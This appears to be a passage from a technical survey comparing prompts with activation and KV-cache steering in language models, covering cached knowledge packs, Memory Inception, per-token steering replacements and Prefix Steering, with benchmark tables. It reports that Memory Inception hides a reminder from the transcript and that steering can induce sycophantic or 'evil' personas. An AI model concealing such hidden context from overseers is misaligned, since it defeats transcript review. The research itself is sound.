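The same text always gives the same cache entries, so a program can compute them ahead of time and leave the text out of the prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) does this with facts. Its program puts passages into a system message, processes them once and saves the cache. When a question arrives, the program loads the cache and processes only the question.

The passages have the same cache entries whether or not a question follows them. In layer 1, an entry depends only on its token and position. In every higher layer, an entry at position $i$ depends only on the output of the layer below at positions up to $i$, which a later question can't affect.

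Pustovit tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from two passages. Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% of 500 questions correctly with either the passages in the prompt or the saved cache, compared with 28.4% without any passages. Llama-3.1-8B got 61.5% of 200 questions right either way. For each model, both methods got the same questions right. The chat formatting had to match, and Qwen3-8B's score fell to 59.2% when the cache held the same passages as raw text. Using the saved cache cut the tokens processed per question by up to 95% in Pustovit's tests, but it doesn't reduce memory use while the model answers, because the entries take up as much room as before.

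Joining separately computed caches can reduce accuracy. On 200 questions that require combining passages, Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% with a single cache. When Pustovit computed two caches separately and joined them end to end, the score fell to 78.0%. Both caches started at position 0, so the rotary encoding gave wrong distances between their tokens. Computing the second cache with the first already loaded raised the score to 84.5%, one question better than the single cache.

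Pustovit attributes the loss to the wrong positions, but the repaired version also lets the second pack attend to the first, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Li separated them by taking the cache of a set of instructions, computed without any other context, rotating its keys to their new positions and inserting it into another prompt. In twelve models, the next-token scores stayed close to those from full recomputation, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.999. The models were mostly deciding which action to take, and the inserted text may have depended less on what came before it in those decisions.

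### Caches that no text produces

A program that can write to the cache can also write entries that didn't come from a text. Pustovit took pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and one careless, and added the difference between their cached values to a fresh cache:

$$V' = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}), \qquad K' = K$$

On 15 coding tasks, this raised a score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for defensive programming in the prompt gave 3.67 and 3.80. Raising $\alpha$ further didn't close the gap, and at $\alpha = 3$ only 20% of Qwen's outputs were valid code. Such an edit can also interfere with facts stored in the cache. Pustovit added a value difference for a formal, detailed style to a cache holding HotpotQA passages. At $\alpha = 2$, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 40.5%, though at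 $\alpha = 0.7$ or less it stayed about the same.

Pustovit remarks that no text could produce such a cache. The reason is simple and applies to ordinary steering too. The layer-1 keys depend only on the tokens and their positions, and in practice different tokens have different keys, so the layer-1 keys identify the whole text. The text then determines every other entry, so no text can produce a cache that has one text's layer-1 keys but differs from that text's cache elsewhere. Adding a vector after layer 1 or any higher layer leaves such a cache. There may still be a text whose cache has nearly the same effect on the reply, and whether a model could report the mismatch is a separate question.

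Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit keys as well as values, but only at one position. They wanted small models to reason step by step. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same worked examples, one including the reasoning (usually from GPT-4o) and the other only the answers. The average difference in keys and values at the last prompt token gave two steering vectors per layer, $S^k_l$ and $S^v_l$. For a new question, the program processes the prompt as usual and then makes a single edit at the matching position, in every layer $l$:

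$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

After this the model writes its reply without further intervention. Adding vectors to the residual stream at every layer would be risky, since each layer passes its shift on to the next. Stored entries don't feed into one another, so an edit at layer 10 leaves the stored entry at layer 11 alone. (New tokens read both, so the effects can still add up in the reply.)

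Pustovit found that adding differences to the keys made the output incoherent, because rotary encoding had already rotated keys from different positions by different angles. Belitsky and colleagues probably avoided this by editing one position with a small key strength, around 0.3 in the model they examined most closely.

Cache steering did about as well as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Across six models and four benchmarks, it scored higher than the prompt in 13 of 24 cases and lower in 11. It scored higher for all six models on science questions (ARC-Challenge) but for only two on school maths (GSM8K). It scored higher than activation steering in 19 of the 24 cases. One edit was enough to influence a long reply. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297 with cache steering, compared with 175 with the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours cache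 steering, because Belitsky and colleagues tuned its settings for each model and benchmark, while the prompt was one fixed sentence. Cache steering was less reliable for unusual formats. In a test of five reasoning styles with a very small model, 95% of the answers followed a "Step 1, Step 2" format, but only 15% followed one with bracketed premises.

Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, and activation steering took about 15. Adding a few thousand numbers shouldn't take 5 milliseconds, so most of the difference probably comes from the software that interrupts the model at each step.

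### Entries at only some layers

Two other methods give the concept positions of its own, as a prompt does, but not at every layer. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) inserts a few extra positions at a middle layer, so they have keys and values only in the layers above. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a written reminder, such as a description of a personality, through the model once and turns its activations into keys and values at a few chosen layers. During the conversation, selected heads in those layers can attend to these stored pairs alongside the ordinary cache, and the reminder never appears in the transcript.

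The result has features of both prompting and steering. How much a head takes from the reminder depends on the query, as with a prompt, but the researcher can also turn its share up or down with a numerical gain, as with a vector. Liu and colleagues store the keys without rotation, so the reminder doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. With $T$ prompt tokens over $L$ layers, and $S$ stored pairs at each of $L_c$ layers, prompting needs

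$$\frac{L\,T}{L_c\,S}$$

times as much storage. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and 5 of them in use, the ratio is 9.6 if $S = T$. Liu and colleagues report savings of 6 to 118 times, where the largest figures also depend on having fewer stored pairs than tokens. They calculated these savings and didn't measure actual memory use.

The personality scores in the table are the shift in the intended trait minus the drift in the other traits, and the dialogue scores are the rating for the new style minus the rating for the old one.

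| Test | Model | Prompting | Contrastive activation addition | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Personality in free text | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Personality in free text | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |
| Change of style in mid-dialogue | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
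| Change of style in mid-dialogue | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| University physics (PHYSICS) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.4% | not tested | 76.9% |
| Applied maths (HARDMath) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.3% | not tested | 63.8% |

Memory Inception and prompting each do better in about half of these comparisons. The dialogue test puts prompting at a disadvantage, because the instructions at the start stayed the same when the user asked for a new style, while Memory Inception could swap its reminder. On Qwen3, Memory Inception's replies were rated lower for quality, at 7.75 against 8.54 for prompting.

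The method needs calibration examples for each kind of task to choose its layers and heads, and some traits need more layers than others. Qwen3's scores for neuroticism, which runs against its usual manner, stayed negative with fewer than ten layers. The Qwen3 version only approximates the published equations, because it treats the whole prompt as one stored pair when it divides attention between prompt and reminder. The reminder is stored outside the conversation, so a program can rebuild the conversation's cache from text without losing the reminder. This also means that someone reading the transcript can't tell it was there, and Liu and colleagues recommend disclosing such reminders to operators and logging their use in any real deployment.

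## Can a steering vector reproduce what a prompt does?

An added word gets a different share of attention at each position, while constant steering adds the same vector everywhere. This difference matters only if the variation is useful. Heyman and Vandeputte examined this by treating the prompt as a kind of steering. A prompt changes the activations at every token of the reply, and anyone who can run the model can compute the change. They then tried to reproduce that change with a much simpler intervention.

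### Subtracting one run from another

Suppose a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial. With an added instruction to be sycophantic, the model writes a flattering reply. Now run the model on that same reply again, word for word, with only the complaint in front of it. The model doesn't choose any words in this second run, it only processes them. Every token of the reply now has two activations, and their difference is what the instruction contributed at that token:

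$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with instruction}} - h_i^{\text{without instruction}}$$

Adding $\Delta_i$ to the second run at each token of the reply would exactly reproduce the first run's activations at that layer. So steering can always reproduce a prompt's effect if the vector can differ at each token. The open question is how much simpler the vectors can be.

The model reads the same reply with and without the instruction, so $\Delta_i$ measures only the instruction's direct effect, not its influence through the words already written. For example, once the reply contains a compliment, the model reads that compliment in both runs.

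Heyman and Vandeputte compute the difference in two ways. In the accumulated version, the second run has no instruction at any layer, so the difference at layer 16 includes everything the instruction did in layers 1 to 16. In the per-layer version, both runs enter layer 16 with the prompted run's activations, except that one has unsteered activations at the instruction's positions. The difference then includes only the instruction's effect through layer 16 itself.

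### Strong on some tokens, weak on others

Constant steering adds a vector with the same direction and length at every token, but the accumulated differences from a prompt turned out to vary a lot in length. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens of a reply and hardly changed them at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same with other traits and models. The changes were strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become either flattering or neutral. This fits the attention formula, in which the instruction's share of attention depends on the query.

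The instruction's direct effect also varied by layer. Some layers showed almost none except on the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with more active layers. Earlier work had found the best single layer for steering each trait by trial and error. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, that layer was the last one where the instruction had a large direct effect, or the one just after it. By that point the model has processed most of the instruction, so one vector can replace nearly all of it.

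### A vector with its own strength at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement for the prompt keeps a single direction $z$ but lets the strength depend on the activation it is about to change:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$$

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2.5 at a full stop and −0.7 in the middle of a word, the replacement adds 2.5 times $\alpha z$ at the full stop and nothing mid-word. The vector $w$ determines which tokens to steer at and $z$ determines the direction, much like a key and a value in attention. The replacement can act at one layer, or at every layer with a separate $w$, $b$ and $z$ for each.

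To train it, they had the model write replies to prompts that included the instruction, and for the personality traits they kept only the coherent replies that showed the trait. They then fitted $w$, $b$ and $z$ to one of two targets. The first is the prompted activations, and training minimises the squared distance to them at the steered layer and every later one. The second is the text of the prompted reply, and training makes that text as probable as possible, ignoring the activations. For the personality traits and the format instructions, they added a penalty that kept the ReLU from returning zero at every token. During training, $\alpha$ is the score a judge gave the reply for showing the trait. Afterwards, a researcher can set it freely.

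Because the replacement learns only from replies in which the prompt worked, it could end up more reliable than the prompt it copies.

### Personality traits

The first test used three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) from Persona Vectors, a 2025 framework that supplies instructions and questions for each trait. A judge model scored how strongly the replies to 20 new questions showed the trait, and another score measured coherence. Because stronger steering makes replies less coherent, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the strength at which each steering method's replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, and compared trait scores at that strength.

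| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant, one layer, trained on activations | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement, one layer, trained on activations | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers, trained on activations | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement, all layers, trained on activations | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
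| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The usual method, adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer, gets less than half of prompting's score on every model. Token-specific strength explains only a small part of the gap on Llama-3.2-3B. Training the vector on prompted activations adds 28.5 points, and letting the strength vary by token adds only another 9.4. With constant strength, steering at all layers instead of one adds 38.4 points, which is enough to beat prompting.

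Varying the strength across tokens helps more on Llama-3.1-8B, by 24.6 points at one layer and 5.1 at all layers. So a vector that is the same at every token can match a prompt for personality traits if each layer has its own vector and the vectors are trained together. However, constant steering at all layers leaves less room for error, because the replies get worse on both scores if $\alpha$ is too high.

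Requiring the replies to be as coherent as prompted ones also affects the score. When coherence is allowed to fall to 80 out of 100, the single-layer replacement's score on Llama-3.2-3B rises from 66.8 to 91.1.

### Topics and formats

AxBench and IFEval test two other kinds of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte used AxBench sets with 500 concepts for each of the two Gemma 2 models. The model has to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0. IFEval uses instructions that a script can check, such as writing in capitals, using no commas or replying in JSON (a data format).

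The table gives the results for steering at all layers. The last column leaves out the instructions that contain a number or a phrase, such as "include three sections".

| Method | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | IFEval without arguments, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, trained on activations | 0.783 | 1.053 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| Constant, trained on text | 0.792 | 0.757 | 50.4 | 59.1 |
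| Replacement, trained on activations | 0.871 | 1.120 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| Replacement, trained on text | 0.690 | 0.827 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 85.7 | 85.4 |

On AxBench, the best replacement beats prompting on both models because it expresses the concept more strongly, though it answers the request less well. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept rating rises from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064 with the replacement, while relevance falls from 1.760 to 1.427. Both changes are smaller on the larger model. Part of the replacement's lead may come from its training data rather than from the way it steers. For each concept, it learns from 72 example replies written by a stronger model, while prompting relies on what Gemma can write by itself.

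On IFEval, by contrast, constant steering does poorly. With the same training on activations at all layers, the constant vectors score 19.0 and the replacement 71.3, while an unsteered model scores 11.4. With training on text at a single layer, the scores are 13.4 and 66.1. Format instructions probably need the unevenness because they apply at particular places. To put an answer in quotation marks, for instance, a model has to do something unusual at the first and last tokens and write normally in between. Heyman and Vandeputte kept $\alpha$ at 1 on this benchmark without tuning it, which may have lowered the constant vectors' scores.

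Even the best replacement is 13.8 points behind prompting here. Part of the gap comes from instructions with arguments. "Include two sections" and "include five sections" share one vector in this setup, so steering can't specify the number of sections. Without such instructions, the gap is 6.7 points. For several instruction types, training on activations made almost no progress, so a single direction per layer apparently can't reproduce the prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions at once but haven't tried it.

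Steering compares better with prompting on the smaller models. With the arguments left out, the all-layer replacement trained on text beats prompting on Phi-3-mini (78.8 to 67.6), Gemma-2-2B (77.6 to 67.8) and Mistral-7B (68.7 to 63.4). Those models follow written instructions less reliably than Gemma-2-9B does, so a method trained only on successes has more failures to correct.

Steering and prompting also work well together. On Gemma-2-9B with all the instructions included, the prompt alone scores 85.7, and the prompt with a single-layer replacement scores 93.1. Even the constant single-layer vector, which does almost nothing by itself, raises the prompt's score to 91.5. These gains suggest that the vectors do more than repeat what the prompt has already done.

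### How close the activations come

A high score doesn't prove that the model is in the same state as after a prompt. For that, Heyman and Vandeputte compare the activations. If $\Delta_i^X$ is the total change that a method $X$ has produced at token $i$ by some layer, the error relative to the prompt is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_i^X \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

An unsteered model has $\Delta_i^X = 0$ and so an error of 1. A method can have a larger error even if it moves every token in the right direction. For example, if a prompt moves one token by 4 and another by 0.5 in the same direction, and a constant vector moves both by 2 in that direction, the errors are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. The vector overshoots at the second token by so much that leaving the model unsteered would have been closer there.

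When Llama-3.2-3B is steered towards sycophancy at a single layer, the average error jumps above 1 at that layer. It falls below 1 in later layers, so the model ends up closer to the prompted state than an unsteered model would be. In individual replies, a constant vector changes all tokens equally at layer 16, but by layer 26 the strength of the change varies across tokens much as it does under a prompt. The later layers have apparently passed the concept on to the tokens where it matters and reduced it elsewhere. This helps explain why constant steering can work even though it is inaccurate for most tokens at the layer where it is applied.

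The replacement at all layers, trained on activations, came closest to reproducing the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compared its error with the error between different instructions that ask for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards, the replacement was closer to the prompt it copied than a reworded prompt was. Constant steering at all layers, trained the same way, also had low errors.

Close activations don't show that steering works the way the prompt does, though. The constant vectors and the replacement's vectors point in quite different directions (their cosine similarity is low), even at layers where both methods reproduce the prompted activations well. Training fits all the layers together, so one layer's vector can make up for another's, and you can't tell what the prompt does in layer 12 from the vector trained for that layer. The comparison also uses replies that the prompted model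 had already written. When writing its own reply, a steered model might choose a different word early on and move further from the prompted state with each sentence.

### AxBench results since then

In July 2025 *On representation steering* could still say that steering lagged behind prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte's paper, dated May 2026, was one of two that month to report a lead. The other has the highest scores of any method discussed here. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the vector with a small network, which looks at the current activation and a written description $c$ of the concept, and moves the activation in $N$ steps:

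$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output, $T$ sets the strength, and $N$ is 3. A fixed steering vector is the special case in which $v_\theta$ does not depend on the activation or the step. The network was trained on about 16,000 concepts. On concepts outside its training set, it scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. On concepts from its training set, it scored 1.025 and 1.185.

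This method differs considerably from adding a vector for "bread". The network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger. It uses the model's own embeddings and first two layers to encode the concept's description, then attends to the encoded words. When Jin and colleagues disabled that attention, the score fell from 1.015 to 0.109. In effect, the concept is still supplied in words, which the network converts into a change in activations at layer 20. Their results show that changes at one layer can convey a topic at least as well as a prompt does, when a trained network computes them separately for every token and concept.

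Steering with a single vector per concept has improved too, but it still scores below prompting. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compute the vector without any training. They take the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all the concepts in the set, and keep only the part that lies in directions where this concept's activations vary more than the others' do. This filters out incidental features such as topic and style. When about 90% of the examples used to build the vectors came from one topic, the unfiltered vector's score fell by 46% and the filtered vector's by 12%. On Gemma-2-9B, their vector scored 0.84 on AxBench, compared with 0.48 for contrastive activation addition and 1.03 for a one-sentence prompt. So some of the weakness of ordinary steering vectors comes from the incidental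 features they contain, which is a separate problem from applying them at constant strength.

The same vector did better than the prompt on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 92.2 on Gemma-2-9B, while the prompt scored 71.9 and the unsteered model 79.5. It also beat the prompt on personality (82.4 to 70.4) and emotional tone (89.4 to 76.7). These traits affect a whole reply, like the ones in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test, whereas AxBench requires a specific subject in an answer about something else. However, Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings for each concept and didn't tune the prompt.

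These comparisons often tune the two methods unequally. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tries 20 steering strengths for each concept and keeps the one with the best overall rating, but uses the average rating for the prompt, which has no strength to adjust. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such a search can take hundreds of sampled replies per vector. To avoid it, they train the strength together with the direction. Jin and colleagues used one strength for all concepts, so the lead they report doesn't depend on such a search.

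Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with few extra parameters, scored 0.641 on Gemma-2-2B in the original AxBench results and 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026). That paper also notes that none of AxBench's 500 concepts is a language, a writing system or an output format. AxBench therefore leaves out nearly everything IFEval tests, so a method can lead on AxBench but trail on IFEval, as Heyman and Vandeputte's does.

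Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They trained and tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement and Jin and colleagues' network, on the two Gemma models under the same conditions. Besides the AxBench ratings, they measured eleven side effects, among them losses in general knowledge, maths, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The all-layer replacement again beat prompting on the AxBench-style score, independently confirming the earlier result. But no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without doing more damage, with the eleven side effects weighted equally. At its best setting on Gemma-2-9B, the replacement worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

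Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using steering trained on English. The table shows changes from the unsteered model. Both ratings use a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Replacement, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
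| Replacement, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 82% |
| Jin and colleagues' network | 1.06 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

Prompting reduces relevance far less relative to its gain, and it keeps its full gain in the other languages. The replacement trained to copy prompted activations keeps most of its gain in those languages, while the network with the highest published scores loses more than half.

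The leads over prompting may also depend on model size. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the AxBench score rises by 0.34 for prompting, by 0.25 for the replacement, and by 0.16 for Jin and colleagues' network on the concepts it was trained on. If scores kept rising at these rates, prompting would be ahead again in somewhat larger models. But two sizes of one 2024 model family are weak evidence for a trend, and none of these studies compares the replacement or the network with prompting on a model of more than 9 billion parameters.

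## Can a brief intervention act like a prompt?

A user writes an instruction once, and it affects the whole reply. Most steering methods compared so far act at every token of the reply, and they tend to damage the model's other abilities. If steering could stop after the first few tokens and still work, it might avoid some of that damage. Zhu and Zhu studied this in October 2026 with a proof about a single attention head and experiments on four models.

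### Making one token do the work of two

Suppose the head that reads "about" with a score of 0 and "bread" with a score of 2 also reads an added prompt token, "French", with a score of 2. The weights for "about", "bread" and "French" are then 1, 7.39 and 7.39. Could a researcher get the same output from the head without "French" by changing only "bread"?

It works if the changed token contributes exactly what the two tokens would have contributed together. Write $t$ for the existing token and $p$ for the prompt token. After steering, the weight and value of $t$ should be

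$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

In the example, "bread" needs a weight of 14.78 and a value halfway between its own and that of "French".

One vector $r$, added to the activation $h_t$, has to produce both changes. Moving $h_t$ halfway towards the activation of "French" gives the right value, because values are a linear function of activations. The score also moves halfway, but since both tokens score 2, it stays at 2, and a weight of 14.78 requires 2.69. The missing 0.69 has to come from a direction $z$ that changes the key and leaves the value alone:

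$$W_V z = 0, \qquad (W_Q h)^\top W_K z \neq 0$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the position that is doing the reading. If such a $z$ exists, then

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

with a suitable number $c$ gives exactly the output that the added word would have given. The condition is easy to meet. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W_V$ turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value. It would take a remarkable coincidence for none of them to affect the score.

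The formula for $r$ contains the prompt token's activation and the reader's query, so you can build this vector only if you already know what the prompt would have done. You can't reuse it as a steering vector on other inputs.

### Which queries the match covers

Later positions attend to the same steered token with different queries. Suppose that at one of them "French" scores −2 while the text tokens score the same as before. If "French" is in the prompt, the head takes 1.6% of its output from "French" and 87% from "bread". With steering, the head can't separate the two, because the steered token's value is a fixed half-and-half mixture of them. If $z$ still contributes 0.69, the steered token's score falls to 0.69 and its weight to 2, so the head takes a third of its output from each of "French", "bread" and "about".

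The match still holds for a new query if the difference between the scores of $p$ and $t$ and the amount that $r$ adds to the score of $t$ both stay the same. The difference depends only on the query's component along $W_K(h_p - h_t)$, and the amount added depends only on its component along $W_K r$. A query can therefore change in any direction at right angles to both, which leaves at least 126 dimensions free if queries have 128 numbers. But the two fixed components determine how much a reader attends to the instruction compared with the word beside it, and this varies greatly from token to token when a model follows a prompt. For queries that break the match, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the nearest query that preserves it.

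Zhu and Zhu extend the theorem to several prompt tokens and several steered tokens that all receive the same $r$. More tokens narrow the family, because the query must preserve the score differences among all of them. Ten prompt tokens and ten steered tokens can rule out up to 20 of the 128 directions. So adding a vector at more positions doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt better.

A layer also has more than one head, and all of them receive the same $r$. Zhu and Zhu construct a small two-head example in which each head has its own matching vector but no single vector matches both. Mismatches can also cancel, however, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs. The proof also holds all other activations fixed, so it doesn't show that a match in one layer carries through to the next.

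The proof also leaves out normalisation and position encoding, but a test on OLMo 3 7B included both. For each of 100 examples, Zhu and Zhu fitted a vector on one input token and three generated tokens to match the effect of four prompt tokens at one query. They then changed the query. The error in the head output was very small for queries inside the family and rose with distance from it. In separate comparisons, errors tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. The geometry therefore seems to hold in a real model, at least for vectors fitted to each case.

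Ordinary steering vectors are less closely connected to the theorem. Zhu and Zhu compared difference-in-means vectors for safety with vectors built to match a safety prompt. They call the two highly correlated in the main text but report only positive similarity and partial alignment in the appendix. Their behavioural experiments use the difference-in-means vectors, so the theorem motivates those experiments but doesn't explain their results.

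### Strength in place of duration

Steering fewer tokens usually requires more strength. By the formula for a single head, $\beta = \lambda \sum_i a_i / a_j$, a strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ at each of 128 equally attended positions corresponds to

$$\beta = 0.1 \times 128 = 12.8$$

at one of them. If the chosen position got twice as much attention as each of the others, 6.45 would be enough.

The formula becomes less trustworthy as the strength is concentrated, because the bound on its error contains $\lambda^2 + \beta^2$. In this example, $\beta^2$ is 164 and $\lambda^2$ is 0.01. A strong intervention can also come close to overwriting the token at the layer where it is applied. In their behavioural experiments, Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the residual stream. At strength 10, a vector at right angles to the activation shrinks the original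 content to about 10% of its size after normalisation.

Gao and colleagues allowed very different steering strengths at different positions. The maximum for a Gemma model was 3 when they steered all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for the last prompt token alone. The number of steered tokens evidently isn't the only thing that matters, because they also went up to 50 when they steered every token of the output. Prompt tokens may be more easily disrupted than output tokens.

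### One token, five tokens or all of them

Zhu and Zhu call their method Prefix Steering. It starts at the final prompt token, whose activations determine the first word of the reply, and stops after a fixed number of positions. In the one-token version, the model writes the entire reply without further intervention.

They tested it on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B, with five target behaviours: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. One format puts the answer in a box (a LaTeX command) and the other gives it in plain text. They measured control as the share of replies in which a judge model found the target behaviour. To see how much steering harmed the model's performance, they measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, for the first three behaviours, and on the maths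 problems, which came from MATH-500, for the two formats.

For safety, sentiment and politeness, Zhu and Zhu built each vector from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. For the formats, they used 50 maths problems to build the vector, another 50 for tuning and 400 for testing. They tried nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth, and chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. Besides adding a vector, they tried COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle with the vector while keeping the activation's length the same.

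Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering throughout and reduced accuracy less. In the safety test on OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer gave a little more control but lowered accuracy further. Stronger steering partly made up for steering fewer tokens, but when steering was applied throughout, extra strength added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, with some loss of accuracy. Zhu and Zhu report the scores only in graphs, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

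On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared the short prefixes with linear and exponential decay of the vector's strength, and with two methods that adjust the strength at each token. Some of these alternatives achieved more control, but none was consistently better on both control and accuracy.

Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so prompting for plain text has to overcome a habit that prompting for a box reinforces. The comparison is a bit unfair to prompting, because each prompt was a fixed, untuned instruction of one or two sentences, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", whereas the steering layer and strength were chosen for each model and behaviour.

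The format results are more surprising because the final answer can come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, whereas a steered refusal begins with "Sorry" immediately. Responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long for the maths problems, compared with 512 for safety, sentiment and politeness. None of the tests covered a conversation with several turns, in which a system prompt would continue to have an effect.

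### When the start is enough

Step-by-step reasoning is another behaviour that seems to depend mainly on how the reply begins. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) steered six models at only the first step of the reply. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set, to find a feature that was more active after a prompt to reason step by step. It then raised that feature once when the prompt asked for a direct answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on school maths (GSM8K).

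| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered at the first step | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

A single intervention produces most of the gain from the prompt in every model. The steered answers are also usually shorter. For Llama-3.1-8B, they average 83 tokens, compared with 234 with the prompt. The two Qwen results probably understate the gain from prompting. On a set of science questions, those models' prompted answers averaged about 510 tokens and varied little in length, which suggests that a limit near 512 tokens cut many of them off. The limit may have cut off some of the maths answers as well.

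The prompt seems to act on this feature mainly at the start of a reply. In the two Llama models, the feature was most active in the first steps of a reply and then faded quickly, with or without the step-by-step prompt. For this behaviour, brief steering may resemble the prompt more closely than steering throughout the reply would.

Steering briefly at the start is less suitable for a behaviour that has to appear at a particular word. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a case study on tense and aspect, found that steering the generated tokens worked more reliably than steering the prompt tokens, which succeeded only when the task was to repeat a sentence. But intervening too late or for too long could change the topic or make the text incoherent. The study covered only a handful of examples.

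When a behaviour recurs, a researcher can repeat a brief intervention. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tried to make a reasoning model spend less time double-checking itself by adding a vector at each paragraph break, where a new check might begin. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B then generated 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems, the loss was 3 to 7 points because the vector also suppressed checks that the model needed.

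### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

Zhu and Zhu made vectors in the usual way but stopped adding them early. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act only on prompt tokens. They trained each vector to make replies containing the concept more probable, so its effect had to last beyond the few tokens it acted on. Steering the first two and last two positions of the prompt worked best. The early positions can influence how the model processes the rest of the prompt, and the last one feeds directly into the first word of the reply.

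Steering every prompt token expressed the concept most strongly, but it had the lowest overall score on all three models tested, tying for lowest on one of them. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, steering every token had a concept rating of 1.58 and an overall score of 0.88, while steering four tokens had a concept rating of 1.33 and an overall score of 1.16. The prompts in that test averaged only 13 to 21 tokens.

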